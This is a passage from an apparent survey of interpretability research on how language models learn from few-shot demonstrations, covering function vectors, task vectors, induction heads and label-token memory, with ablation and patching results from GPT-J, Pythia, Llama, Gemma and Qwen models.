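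Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted to produce a vector for another task. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model could be asked to copy the first item, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. Adding the vectors for "copy the last" and "capital of the first", then subtracting "copy the first", should give a vector for "capital of the last". In GPT-J, this composite reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from demonstrations of the full task and 32% for ordinary few-shot prompting. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last item into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% for few-shot prompting. Selecting an item and transforming it are therefore separable for some tasks, but not all.

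### Patching in a whole hidden state

Hendel and colleagues didn't look for particular heads. Their procedure takes everything in the residual stream at the final separator, which in their prompts is an arrow:

1. Write a prompt with the demonstrations, a dummy query such as "Plum", and an arrow.
2. Run the model and record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector, $\theta$.
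3. Write a second prompt that contains only the real query and an arrow. Run the model on it, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with $\theta$ after layer $L$, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Try different values of $L$ on a separate set of queries and keep the best one.

The dummy query ensures that $\theta$ can't contain the answer to the real query. The second prompt has no demonstrations, so the later layers can't attend to them. If the model still answers correctly, its few-shot behaviour can be split into a stage that turns the demonstrations into $\theta$ and a stage that applies $\theta$ to the query.

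Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Patching kept about 80 to 90% of the few-shot accuracy, while the models reached only 10 to 20% without demonstrations or a patch. Todd and colleagues got a much lower accuracy with the averaged residual stream, 9.5% for GPT-J over the six tasks, but they used a quite different intervention. They added an average to the existing state, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the state at the arrow and searched for the best layer.

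The later layers might still use the demonstrations when they are available. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in the vector of a different task that takes the same kind of input. In one pair of tasks, the demonstrations mapped each letter to the next letter of the alphabet, and the vector came from a task that capitalises letters.

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no patch | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch |
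|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly performed the vector's task, even though the prompt was full of demonstrations of the other task. This is stronger evidence than transfer to an empty prompt, because the later layers could have used the demonstrations instead. They may still have used them directly to some extent, especially for the first two pairs, where accuracy was well below 0.9.

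Like the function vector, $\theta$ can be converted into vocabulary probabilities. In LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens for the capitals task included "capital", "cities", "Paris" and "London". The prompts never contained the word "capital", so $\theta$ contains some description of the task as well as examples of its outputs.

### How the demonstrations build the vector

Neither extraction procedure shows how the model builds the vector. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced this on five tasks in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They tested which positions in a prompt need information from which others. To cut the link from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B reads from A, in every layer and head, with those from a prompt of random words. All other positions could still read A normally.

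The simplest circuit they tried has three kinds of link. The output of each demonstration reads its own input, the final separator reads all the outputs, and the final separator also reads the query. Each demonstration is thus processed in isolation, and the results come together only at the end. With ten demonstrations, this was nearly enough for some tasks and far from enough for others:

| Task | Full model | Isolated demonstrations | With links between demonstrations |
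|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | not needed |
| Present to past | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalisation | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The added links run from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output, or to all later outputs for capitalisation. Adding them recovers at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on every task. In the first stage, which Bakalova and colleagues call contextualisation, demonstrations pick up information from earlier demonstrations in the lower half of the layers. In the second, aggregation, the final separator collects the results, mostly in middle and upper layers. The heads that score highest on Todd and colleagues' test mostly belong to the aggregation stage. The circuits also worked in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2, although in those models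 isolated demonstrations alone gave about 0.8 accuracy on capitals.

Bakalova and colleagues then varied the information each link could carry. When the final separator received information from demonstrations in a different but valid prompt, accuracy hardly changed, so the separator depends on the task rather than the particular words. When the demonstrations were pairs such as France–London and Canada–Beijing, which have the right types but the wrong relation, four of the five tasks failed. The exception was naming a person's sport, which kept over 90% of its accuracy. This is a case of task recognition, since apparently the demonstrations only have to indicate that the inputs are people and the outputs are sports, and the model can supply the relation from pretraining.

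The links between demonstrations carry less specific information. In the country-to-capital task, cutting these links hurt performance only when the replacement inputs weren't countries or the replacement outputs weren't capitals. Plausibly, a single pair can often be interpreted in several ways, and the neighbouring pairs help narrow them down.

They tested this with English verbs whose past tense is the same as the present, such as "put". A demonstration that maps "put" to "put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. When seven of the ten demonstrations used such verbs, the full model still scored 95%, but the circuit with isolated demonstrations fell from its usual 93% to 56%, mostly because it copied the query. A larger set of links between demonstrations brought accuracy back to about 90%.

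The patches suggest that the clear demonstrations dominate because the model represents them differently when ambiguous ones are around them, not because they make "put" count as an example of the past tense. When the final separator received the ambiguous demonstrations as represented in an entirely ambiguous prompt, accuracy stayed at 90%. When it received the clear demonstrations as represented in an entirely clear prompt, accuracy fell to 46%.

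### A weighted sum of examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked out how that happens. Todd and colleagues had averaged over prompts, but Wang and colleagues took the summed head outputs from one prompt at a time. To find the contribution $v_i$ of demonstration $i$, they let the final token attend only to that demonstration and the query. They then fitted

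$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^n w_i v_i$$

with one weight for each position in the prompt, shared across a whole batch of prompts. The shared weights make this a fairly demanding test, because the fit can't be adjusted to each prompt. In the main experiments, on Gemma-2 2B with three or five demonstrations, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925. The sum also worked when they injected it into prompts without demonstrations. In their slides, Wang and colleagues put its accuracy at 97% or more of the real vector's.

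On ordinary tasks, the function-vector heads tend to attend more to later demonstrations, and links between demonstrations make this attention somewhat more even. With ambiguous verbs, the links direct more attention to the clear demonstrations. In prompts where three of the ten demonstrations were clear, those three received 32% of the heads' attention when Wang and colleagues blocked the links and 61% when they left them in place.

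A toy calculation shows the effect of shifting attention toward clear demonstrations. Suppose that a clear demonstration contributes a vector $p$ for "past tense", an ambiguous one contributes half $p$ and half $c$ for "copy", and all the attention goes to demonstrations. If the clear ones receive 32% of the attention, the sum is $0.66p+0.34c$, so the past tense outweighs copying by about two to one. If they receive 61%, the sum is $0.805p+0.195c$, or about four to one. The contributions still add up in the same way, but the answer is much less likely to be a copy.

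Links between demonstrations could improve the vector by changing where the heads attend (through queries and keys) or what they collect there (through values). Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking queries and keys from a run with the links and values from a run without them, and the reverse. Let $F(a,b)$ be the accuracy of the resulting vector, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the run with links and 0 otherwise, and $b$ does the same for the values. The average benefit of the better attention is

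$$\phi_{QK}=\tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

and swapping the roles of $a$ and $b$ gives the benefit of the better values. Across Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models, attention usually contributed more and helped more consistently. Changing the values sometimes helped and sometimes made the vector worse.

Bakalova and colleagues also replaced the keys or queries at the aggregation stage with ones from other valid prompts and saw almost no effect, for example 0.81 against 0.80 on capitals. This is consistent with the previous result because every demonstration in those prompts was about equally informative, so it didn't matter much which ones the heads attended to. Both results suggest that the heads don't mainly look for demonstrations that resemble the query. These tasks therefore differ from the sentence-labelling prompts in which Gao and Gao found a lookup by class.

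Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) also studied Gemma-2 2B, using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. According to Bakalova and colleagues, the study found features that detect the task within the demonstrations and separate features at the final separator that execute it. This fits the two-stage picture well. However, the study's circuit merged all demonstrations into one, so it couldn't show whether they influence each other.

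### Does the vector act like a single demonstration?

If the vector is a sum over demonstrations, some information may get lost in the summing. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a patched task vector works like one demonstration made by blending the originals. They derive the idea from transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax. After one layer, the best such model predicts $Wx$ for the query $x$, where, up to scale,

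$$W=\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

This is the same weighted sum of the demonstrations' outputs as in the single gradient step in the first section, except that the outputs are now vectors. Combining the demonstrations with weights $\beta_i$ leaves one input, $\bar x=\sum_i\beta_i x_i$, and one output, $\bar y=\sum_i\beta_i y_i$. The prediction becomes $\bar y\,(\bar x\cdot x)$, so $W$ now has rank one and the prediction is a multiple of $\bar y$ for every query.

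Such a matrix can swap two vectors $x$ and $y$ only if they are equal or opposite. If it maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both are multiples of $\bar y$, so $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice returns $x$ but also multiplies it by $c^2$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. These values correspond to copying ($y=x$) and reversal ($y=-x$), and Dong and colleagues associate reversal with antonyms.

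To test the prediction in Llama-7B, they mixed tasks with their inverses. In a case-swapping prompt, for instance, some demonstrations turn "a" into "A" and others turn "B" into "b". Each cell below gives few-shot accuracy, then accuracy with a task vector, both from ten demonstrations:

| Task | Forward | Inverse | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
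| Present to gerund | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| Present to past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |

The clearest result is from case swapping, where few-shot prompting was perfect but the task vector usually produced the right letter in a random case. The past-tense result is less informative because even few-shot prompting scored only 0.52. As predicted, the task vector did much better on copying (0.98) and antonyms (0.73, against 0.83 with demonstrations).

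The experiment is good evidence that a single task vector doesn't fully capture mixed tasks, but weaker evidence for the rank-one explanation. Taken literally, that explanation implies that the model also couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", because every prediction would be a multiple of the same vector. Yet the task vector scored 0.91 on that task. A pretrained model has presumably stored the capital letters and only needs the vector to specify which operation to apply. The mixed task might then fail because a blend of "make upper case" and "make lower case" doesn't specify either one.

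Dong and colleagues also tried patching a different task vector into every arrow of a few-shot prompt, which should help if a single vector isn't enough. In Llama-13B with four demonstrations, this raised accuracy on the mixed tasks to 72.5%, from 70.4% when only the last arrow was patched. The gain is consistent with that explanation but too small to be strong evidence for it.

### Where the vector appears, and for which tasks

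In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that transferable task vectors appear intermittently as the model reads demonstrations, rather than being refined steadily. They used question-and-answer prompts with Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Vectors from the colon just before an answer transferred the task well, and they improved with more demonstrations. Vectors from other formatting tokens, such as "Q" or the line break, gave accuracy close to zero on most tasks.

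Yet a simple linear classifier could use any of these tokens to identify, almost perfectly, which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. Information about the task is present nearly everywhere after the first full demonstration, but in most places it isn't in a form that can make the model perform the task. This is a good reason to be careful with evidence from classifiers alone.

Some tasks didn't transfer well even from the right token. Two of the 14 tasks involved counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. Few-shot accuracy on these rose with more demonstrations, but vectors from 32-demonstration prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy. When an answer had several parts, each requiring a different task, the vector at the colon supported only the first part. Vectors for the later parts formed at the commas between parts, and patching a comma alone didn't fully restore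 those parts. Li and colleagues point out that they patched one token and one layer at a time, so the missing information may be spread over several places. If so, these tasks have no single compact vector like the one that works for antonyms.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, studied negation, which depends on sentence structure. They gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B sentences from reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negating word, here "not", and another was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. They tested function vectors and task vectors only on sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations, so a perfect vector would have scored 100%.

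The vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B when finding the negating word, but between 0 and 50% when finding the scope, depending on the model and the answer format. Answer length may be part of the reason, since the scope usually spans several words and most earlier successes involved one-token answers. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors also did poorly when the model had to give only the last word of the scope. Task vectors did better than function vectors here, perhaps because overwriting the state removes earlier results that would otherwise interfere.

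There is also some doubt about how abstract the vectors are. Todd and colleagues inserted GPT-J's function vectors into 20 other prompt templates, with different prefixes and separators, and still got 40% accuracy without demonstrations, compared with 6% for the model alone. But Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning they have almost no direction in common. The two results are compatible because a vector from one format can trigger the task in another, even if the model would have built a different vector there. A function vector is therefore probably one of several states that lead to the same behaviour, rather than the model's only representation of a concept such as "antonym".

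## Induction heads and function-vector heads compared across models

Induction heads and function-vector heads can attend to the same tokens at the end of a few-shot prompt, so attention patterns don't show which kind of head the answer depends on. Ablations on few-shot tasks test this more directly, and the first results seemed to favour induction heads.

### Early evidence for induction heads

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads, on 14 question-answering and reasoning tasks. Testing each head separately would have taken too long, so they estimated its importance from gradients:

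$$I_h=\mathbb{E}\left|A_h\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the output were zero. Removing heads 10% at a time, starting with the least important, hardly changed average accuracy until about 70% were gone.

They also scored every head on repeated random tokens. The model's total prefix-matching score fell steeply only after they had removed about 40% of the heads, so the least important heads did little prefix matching. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, which means even unimportant heads can copy.

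Bansal and colleagues found an overlap between two rankings, but they never removed the induction heads as a group, so they didn't test whether few-shot accuracy depends on them. Their importance score also captures everything a head contributes to the answer, including processing the question. Head rankings from five-shot prompts correlated almost as well with rankings from prompts without demonstrations (0.37) as with one-shot rankings (0.41), which suggests that the rankings mostly reflect something other than the use of demonstrations.

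Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads directly in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% and 3%, about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

Their "repetition" task labels letter sequences like "X H X H" as "Foo" and random ones like "Z E W F" as "Bar". A "word pairs" task labels a fruit followed by an animal as "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession as "Bar". A four-way version adds two kinds of pair and two labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 10 demonstrations for the two-way tasks and 20 for the four-way task.

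| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, four-way pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, four-way pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

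The effect also appeared on ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy improved with ten demonstrations compared with none. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads cut this gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film-review sentiment, removing the top heads made the model less accurate with demonstrations than without them. The exception was hate-speech detection, where removing the top heads reduced the gain no more than removing random ones.

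In a further experiment, they left the heads in place but blocked the attention that defines induction. In the word-pair tasks, no token could attend to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category. In the letter tasks, they blocked only attention to labels, colons and line breaks. Blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads did about as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in the top 3% did more damage than full removal, lowering repetition accuracy to 61.2% rather than 72.5%. This may be because a blocked head still has to distribute its attention over other tokens, so it may write misleading information into the residual stream.

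The blocking experiment is not entirely specific to induction, because it stops the final colon from attending to earlier labels, and function-vector heads rely on the same attention. If some of the selected heads carry a function vector, blocking would disable that too.

### Removing one kind of head while sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They measured induction on random sequences of 50 tokens repeated once, and used Todd and colleagues' test with shuffled labels for the function-vector score.

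The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads were mostly different heads. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads, and a 5% overlap is one head. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

Yet the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. In a model with 1,024 heads, that means ranks of roughly 50 to 100 on the induction list. Ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score therefore probably removes many function-vector heads too, so a researcher can't tell which type of head caused the drop in performance.

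Yin and Steinhardt's solution was ablation "with exclusion":

1. Score every head for both properties, and mark the top 2% on each list.
2. To remove $n$ induction heads, go down the induction list and skip any head in the top 2% for function vectors, until $n$ heads have been chosen.
3. Mean-ablate the chosen heads, averaging over the task prompts.
4. Measure accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations, and compare it with accuracy after removing $n$ random heads.
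5. Repeat the procedure with the two lists swapped.

They varied $n$ from 1 to 20% of all heads. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so that the function-vector heads would not have an advantage on familiar tasks.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as in the earlier work, but removing function-vector heads hurt it even more. The effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads became more alike as $n$ grew, as one would expect if the two ablated sets increasingly shared heads. With exclusion, the effect of removing induction heads nearly disappeared, and in models above 1 billion parameters it was comparable to that of removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

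The two head types had similar effects on accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened with model size. Stronger function-vector heads in larger models don't seem to explain this trend, because function-vector scores had no clear relation to model size. The scores were unusually high in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and low in Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the size of each head may matter, since those two Pythia models have large heads for their parameter count.

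These results change how to interpret the overlap in OPT-66B. If function-vector heads usually have fairly high induction scores, the heads ranked most important would tend to have high prefix-matching scores even if in-context learning depended mostly on function vectors.

The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova is harder to resolve. Yin and Steinhardt attribute it to heads that are both induction and function-vector heads, but this can't easily explain the damage from removing only 1% of heads. When no head ranks in the top 2% for both, excluding shared heads can affect only ablations larger than 2%. Llama-3-8B may have more overlap, but it wasn't among the twelve models.

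The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. To recognise "X H X H" as a repetition, the model has to detect that letters recur within the query, and token matching helps with that even before labels are involved. Removing induction heads could therefore stop the model from detecting the pattern rather than from learning its label. This fits the small loss on two-way word pairs after a 1% ablation, but not the 23-point loss on four-way pairs, which don't have that kind of repetition. Running Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with exclusion would be a more direct test.

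Yin and Steinhardt select the two kinds of head by different criteria. A head gets a high function-vector score by changing the answers to few-shot prompts, and a high induction score by attending to certain positions in random text. It is therefore less surprising that function-vector heads matter for few-shot accuracy. Scoring and testing on separate tasks rules out heads that are useful only for the scoring tasks, but function-vector heads are still chosen for their effect on few-shot answers. Because most concept heads score low on random tokens, the null result applies mainly to literal induction.

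### The ranking by token-loss difference

The ranking of the two head types was different for token-loss difference, which Yin and Steinhardt measured on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of documents, again with exclusion. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the difference more than removing function-vector heads, although this gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads.

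This resolves most of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, whose ablations measured token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, by Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues, reports that few-shot performance improved while token-loss difference fell during the training of models with about 3 billion parameters. The difference fell because the models' predictions of early tokens improved faster than their predictions of late ones. Someone using token-loss difference to track few-shot ability would have wrongly concluded that it was declining.

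### Heads that change type during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads in the seven Pythia models across eight training checkpoints. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and continued to strengthen until the end of training.

Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were about as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. These scores then fell gradually as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that turned into induction heads.

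Their preferred explanation, which they label a conjecture, is that models first learn induction, a simple copying mechanism, and some induction heads later develop into function-vector heads, which are more effective. This fits the finding that few-shot accuracy starts to rise around when induction heads appear and continues to rise as function-vector heads strengthen. But some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head.

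Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention had become more varied, even though it could still perform induction. Ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot, which is evidence against this idea. If the heads' usefulness depended on induction, ablating these ones should have done less damage.

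The trajectories show that induction behavior came before function-vector behavior in the same heads, but not that the first was necessary for the second. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Models that grow or repeat their layers

The balance between the two head types also depends on how a model gets its depth. Kapl and colleagues compared three models, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

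- The dense baseline has 36 separate layers from the start.
- The grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates its middle four until it has 36. The copies then train independently.
- The looped model has 28 separate layers but runs eight of them twice, so each token still passes through 36 layers.

They used Yin and Steinhardt's method of exclusion to ablate 1 to 20% of the heads, counting a head in the looped block once for each pass. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more. This replicates Yin and Steinhardt's main contrast in newly trained models. For larger ablations, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the baseline on both measures. The importance of function-vector heads relative to the baseline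 varied between models and sizes.

The few-shot comparison may understate the role of induction heads. Kapl and colleagues replaced head outputs only at the last position of the prompt and during the answer, so induction heads could still operate normally within the demonstrations. Function-vector heads, by contrast, have much of their effect at the last position.

The test on ordinary text replaced head outputs at every position and measured the increase in loss at each one. Early in the text, apart from the first few tokens, removing 9% of heads increased loss more when they were function-vector heads than when they were induction heads. The effect of removing function-vector heads then mostly levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position, presumably because longer contexts contain more earlier matches. In the grown and looped models, the effect of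 removing induction heads eventually became the larger of the two. In the baseline, function-vector heads remained more important over the full 4,096 tokens.

In the grown model, duplication spreads induction heads through the network. Ten of the model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer network, which were already matching prefixes before the first duplication. But stronger induction heads can't fully explain the greater reliance on them, because the looped model finished with induction scores close to the baseline's.

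A separate experiment with small image-labelling models suggests a broader preference for context. The models could answer each training query either from labelled examples in the same sequence or from a memorised link between image and label. The grown and looped models retained more of their ability to use the examples than a dense model of the same depth, but learned the fixed links less well. Kapl and colleagues suggest that reusing early layers may prevent memorised solutions from displacing those that depend on context. They trained only one language model of each type at each size, so some of the differences between the language models could be due to chance variation between training runs.

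### How large the tested models are

The interventions cover very different ranges of model size, depending on the type of head and on what the researchers did to it:

| Intervention | Largest model | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing induction heads | InternLM2-20B | Crosbie and Shutova |
| Removing induction heads but sparing function-vector heads | Llama 2 7B | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Removing function-vector heads | Llama 2 7B | Yin and Steinhardt |
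| Adding a function vector built from selected heads | Llama 2 70B | Todd and colleagues |
| Removing heads by general importance | OPT-66B | Bansal and colleagues |

The 70-billion-parameter result shows that a function vector can be enough to make a large model perform a task, but not that the function-vector heads are necessary, since other components might compensate if those heads were removed. The evidence that few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads therefore comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters. The trend toward function-vector heads may continue in larger models, but the largest current systems are so much bigger that extrapolating to them is uncertain.

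None of these studies intervened on a model above 70 billion parameters or on a closed commercial model. Ablation and patching require access to a model's internal activations, which the developers of closed models generally don't give to outside researchers.

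## Label tokens as a memory that the query reads

Ranking heads by their effect on few-shot accuracy doesn't show where a model stores information from each demonstration. When a prompt asks the model to label sentences, several studies suggest that it stores this information at the label tokens. A label token can attend to the sentence before it, so its residual stream can hold information about both the sentence and the label. Heads at the end of the prompt can then retrieve the labels of sentences that resemble the query.

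### Label words as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that label words gather information from the demonstrations in early layers and that the final position draws on them in later layers. They tested GPT-J and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) on four labelling tasks with one demonstration per class.

To test the first claim, they stopped the label words from attending to anything earlier in the prompt. This substantially changed the models' answers when done in the first five layers. Doing it in the last five, or isolating random non-label words instead, had almost no effect. For the second claim, they checked whether the final position's attention to a label word predicts the answer. About 80% of the time, late-layer attention to a label was higher in a prompt where the model chose that label than in one where it didn't. This correlation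 doesn't show that the attention causes the answer, since heads might attend to a label after other heads have already determined the answer.

In a more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues compressed the demonstrations by running them once and keeping only the hidden states at the label words and at formatting words such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J's accuracy was 55.6% with these states and 56.8% with the full demonstrations. It fell to 31.5% when they kept the states at random non-label words instead of the label words, and to 40.8% when they supplied the labels and formatting as plain text. So the states at the label words contain more information than the labels themselves. But the best of twenty random selections reached 52.3%, which suggests that other positions hold much of the same information. Compression reduced GPT2-XL's accuracy more, from 51.9% to 45.0%.

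### Three steps from text to label

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) splits the process into three steps. The model first encodes each text at the token just before its label, often a colon. Attention heads then copy that encoding into the label token, which also represents the label itself. Finally, heads at the query's last token find label tokens whose stored encoding resembles the query's and copy their labels. The last two steps work like a previous-token head and an induction head, except that they match whole texts instead of single tokens.

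Cho and colleagues tested the steps in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, they fitted a simple classifier to identify a text's class from the state at the colon, then applied it to the state at the label token. In the middle layers, the classifier still identified the class, even when they had replaced the label with a wrong one. A label token therefore holds information about the preceding text that doesn't come from the label itself. The results for the third step were less clear, because more than half of the heads that attended strongly to label tokens didn't favour the correct ones.

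They then cut attention links in Llama 3 8B, which labelled 68.55% of queries correctly with four demonstrations and 50.65% with none. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after cutting each link in every layer:

| Link cut | Change | Same number of random links |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text to its colon | −28.38 | −0.55 |
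| Demonstration's colon to its label | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Labels to the query's colon | −10.22 | −0.06 |

If the labels were the only route from the demonstrations to the answer, the last cut should have removed all 17.9 points that the demonstrations add. It removed about 10, so there must be other routes, and Cho and colleagues found some evidence that later colons read earlier ones directly. The cut between colon and label has the smallest effect, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which this link fills the memory. Perhaps the label token also reads the words of the sentence directly, which the cut doesn't prevent. The cut in the first row leaves accuracy at about 38%, well below the score without demonstrations, so it must do some damage beyond removing what the demonstrations contribute.

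### A key and a value at each label

Gao and Gao set out to establish what a label token stores and which heads read it, in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They call the residual stream at a label token a slot and describe it as holding a key, the class of the preceding sentence, and a value, the identity of the label. The foo/bar prompt from the first section would fill four slots:

| Slot | Sentence | Key | Value |
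|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bread was stale and the staff ignored us | unpleasant | bar |
| 2 | We laughed all evening and stayed for dessert | pleasant | foo |
| 3 | My parcel came a week late and broken | unpleasant | bar |
| 4 | The view from the cabin was worth the climb | pleasant | foo |

The query, "Nobody answered the phone for an hour", matches slots 1 and 3, and both of them hold "bar".

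Keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. If the account is right, a change to the labels should reach the answer through the values at the label tokens, and a change to a sentence should reach it through the keys. Gao and Gao made both changes in Qwen3-4B and patched the keys or the values of the eight readers with the most selective attention. The figures are changes in the margin, in nats:

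| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange "foo" and "bar" throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The crossed pattern is good evidence for the distinction, because a patch that only disturbed the model would be unlikely to act through the values in one case and the keys in the other. But the eight readers account for less than a third of either effect. Patching the values at the label tokens for all heads in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. For the changed sentence, patching the label tokens in those layers accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. The paper's main text attributes the 2.35 nats to the keys alone, but its table of effects lists keys and values together, so the results for the eight readers separate the two more clearly.

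A few sets of keys and values carry much of the label's identity to the readers. In Qwen3-4B, four heads share each set, so layers 21 to 29 have 72 sets. Three of those sets carried about half of the label exchange.

### Writing the class into the label token

About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from a label token back to the words of its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label token's residual stream. The class is represented along one direction per task, which is the same whichever label follows. The top twenty heads account for 64 to 92% of the effect, but none accounts for more than 5%. Gao and Gao found that ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads. The evidence for these heads' role therefore depends on patching, and nobody has yet shown that the model needs these heads in particular.

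In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect of a changed sentence came from the label tokens in layers 7 to 20, and layers 0 to 6 contributed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues found that earlier layers, the first five, mattered most. But they had cut the label words off from all earlier text, so those words also lost whatever the context reveals about their role in the prompt.

The models never learned to use classes such as odd and even, but when Gao and Gao added a class direction by hand to the matching label tokens and to the query, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it to only the label tokens or only the query had almost no effect. The result shows that the later stages can use a class once the model represents it, and that the failure lies at least partly in the encoding. It doesn't show that the model could learn the classes itself, because the experimenters had to work them out for it.

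### Matching the query to the labels

In Qwen3-4B, much of the information about the query sentence's class at the final arrow comes from the two heads whose outputs carried 40% of the effect of changing that class. The direction they write is almost perpendicular to the class direction stored at the label tokens, with a cosine of 0.07. The two directions can still match because a reader head multiplies the one at the final arrow by $W_Q$ and the one at the label tokens by $W_K$ before comparing them, and these learned matrices can map different directions onto the same one. Consistent with this, 64% of what the two heads write lies in directions that change the reader heads' matching scores, compared with 4% for a random set of directions of the same size.

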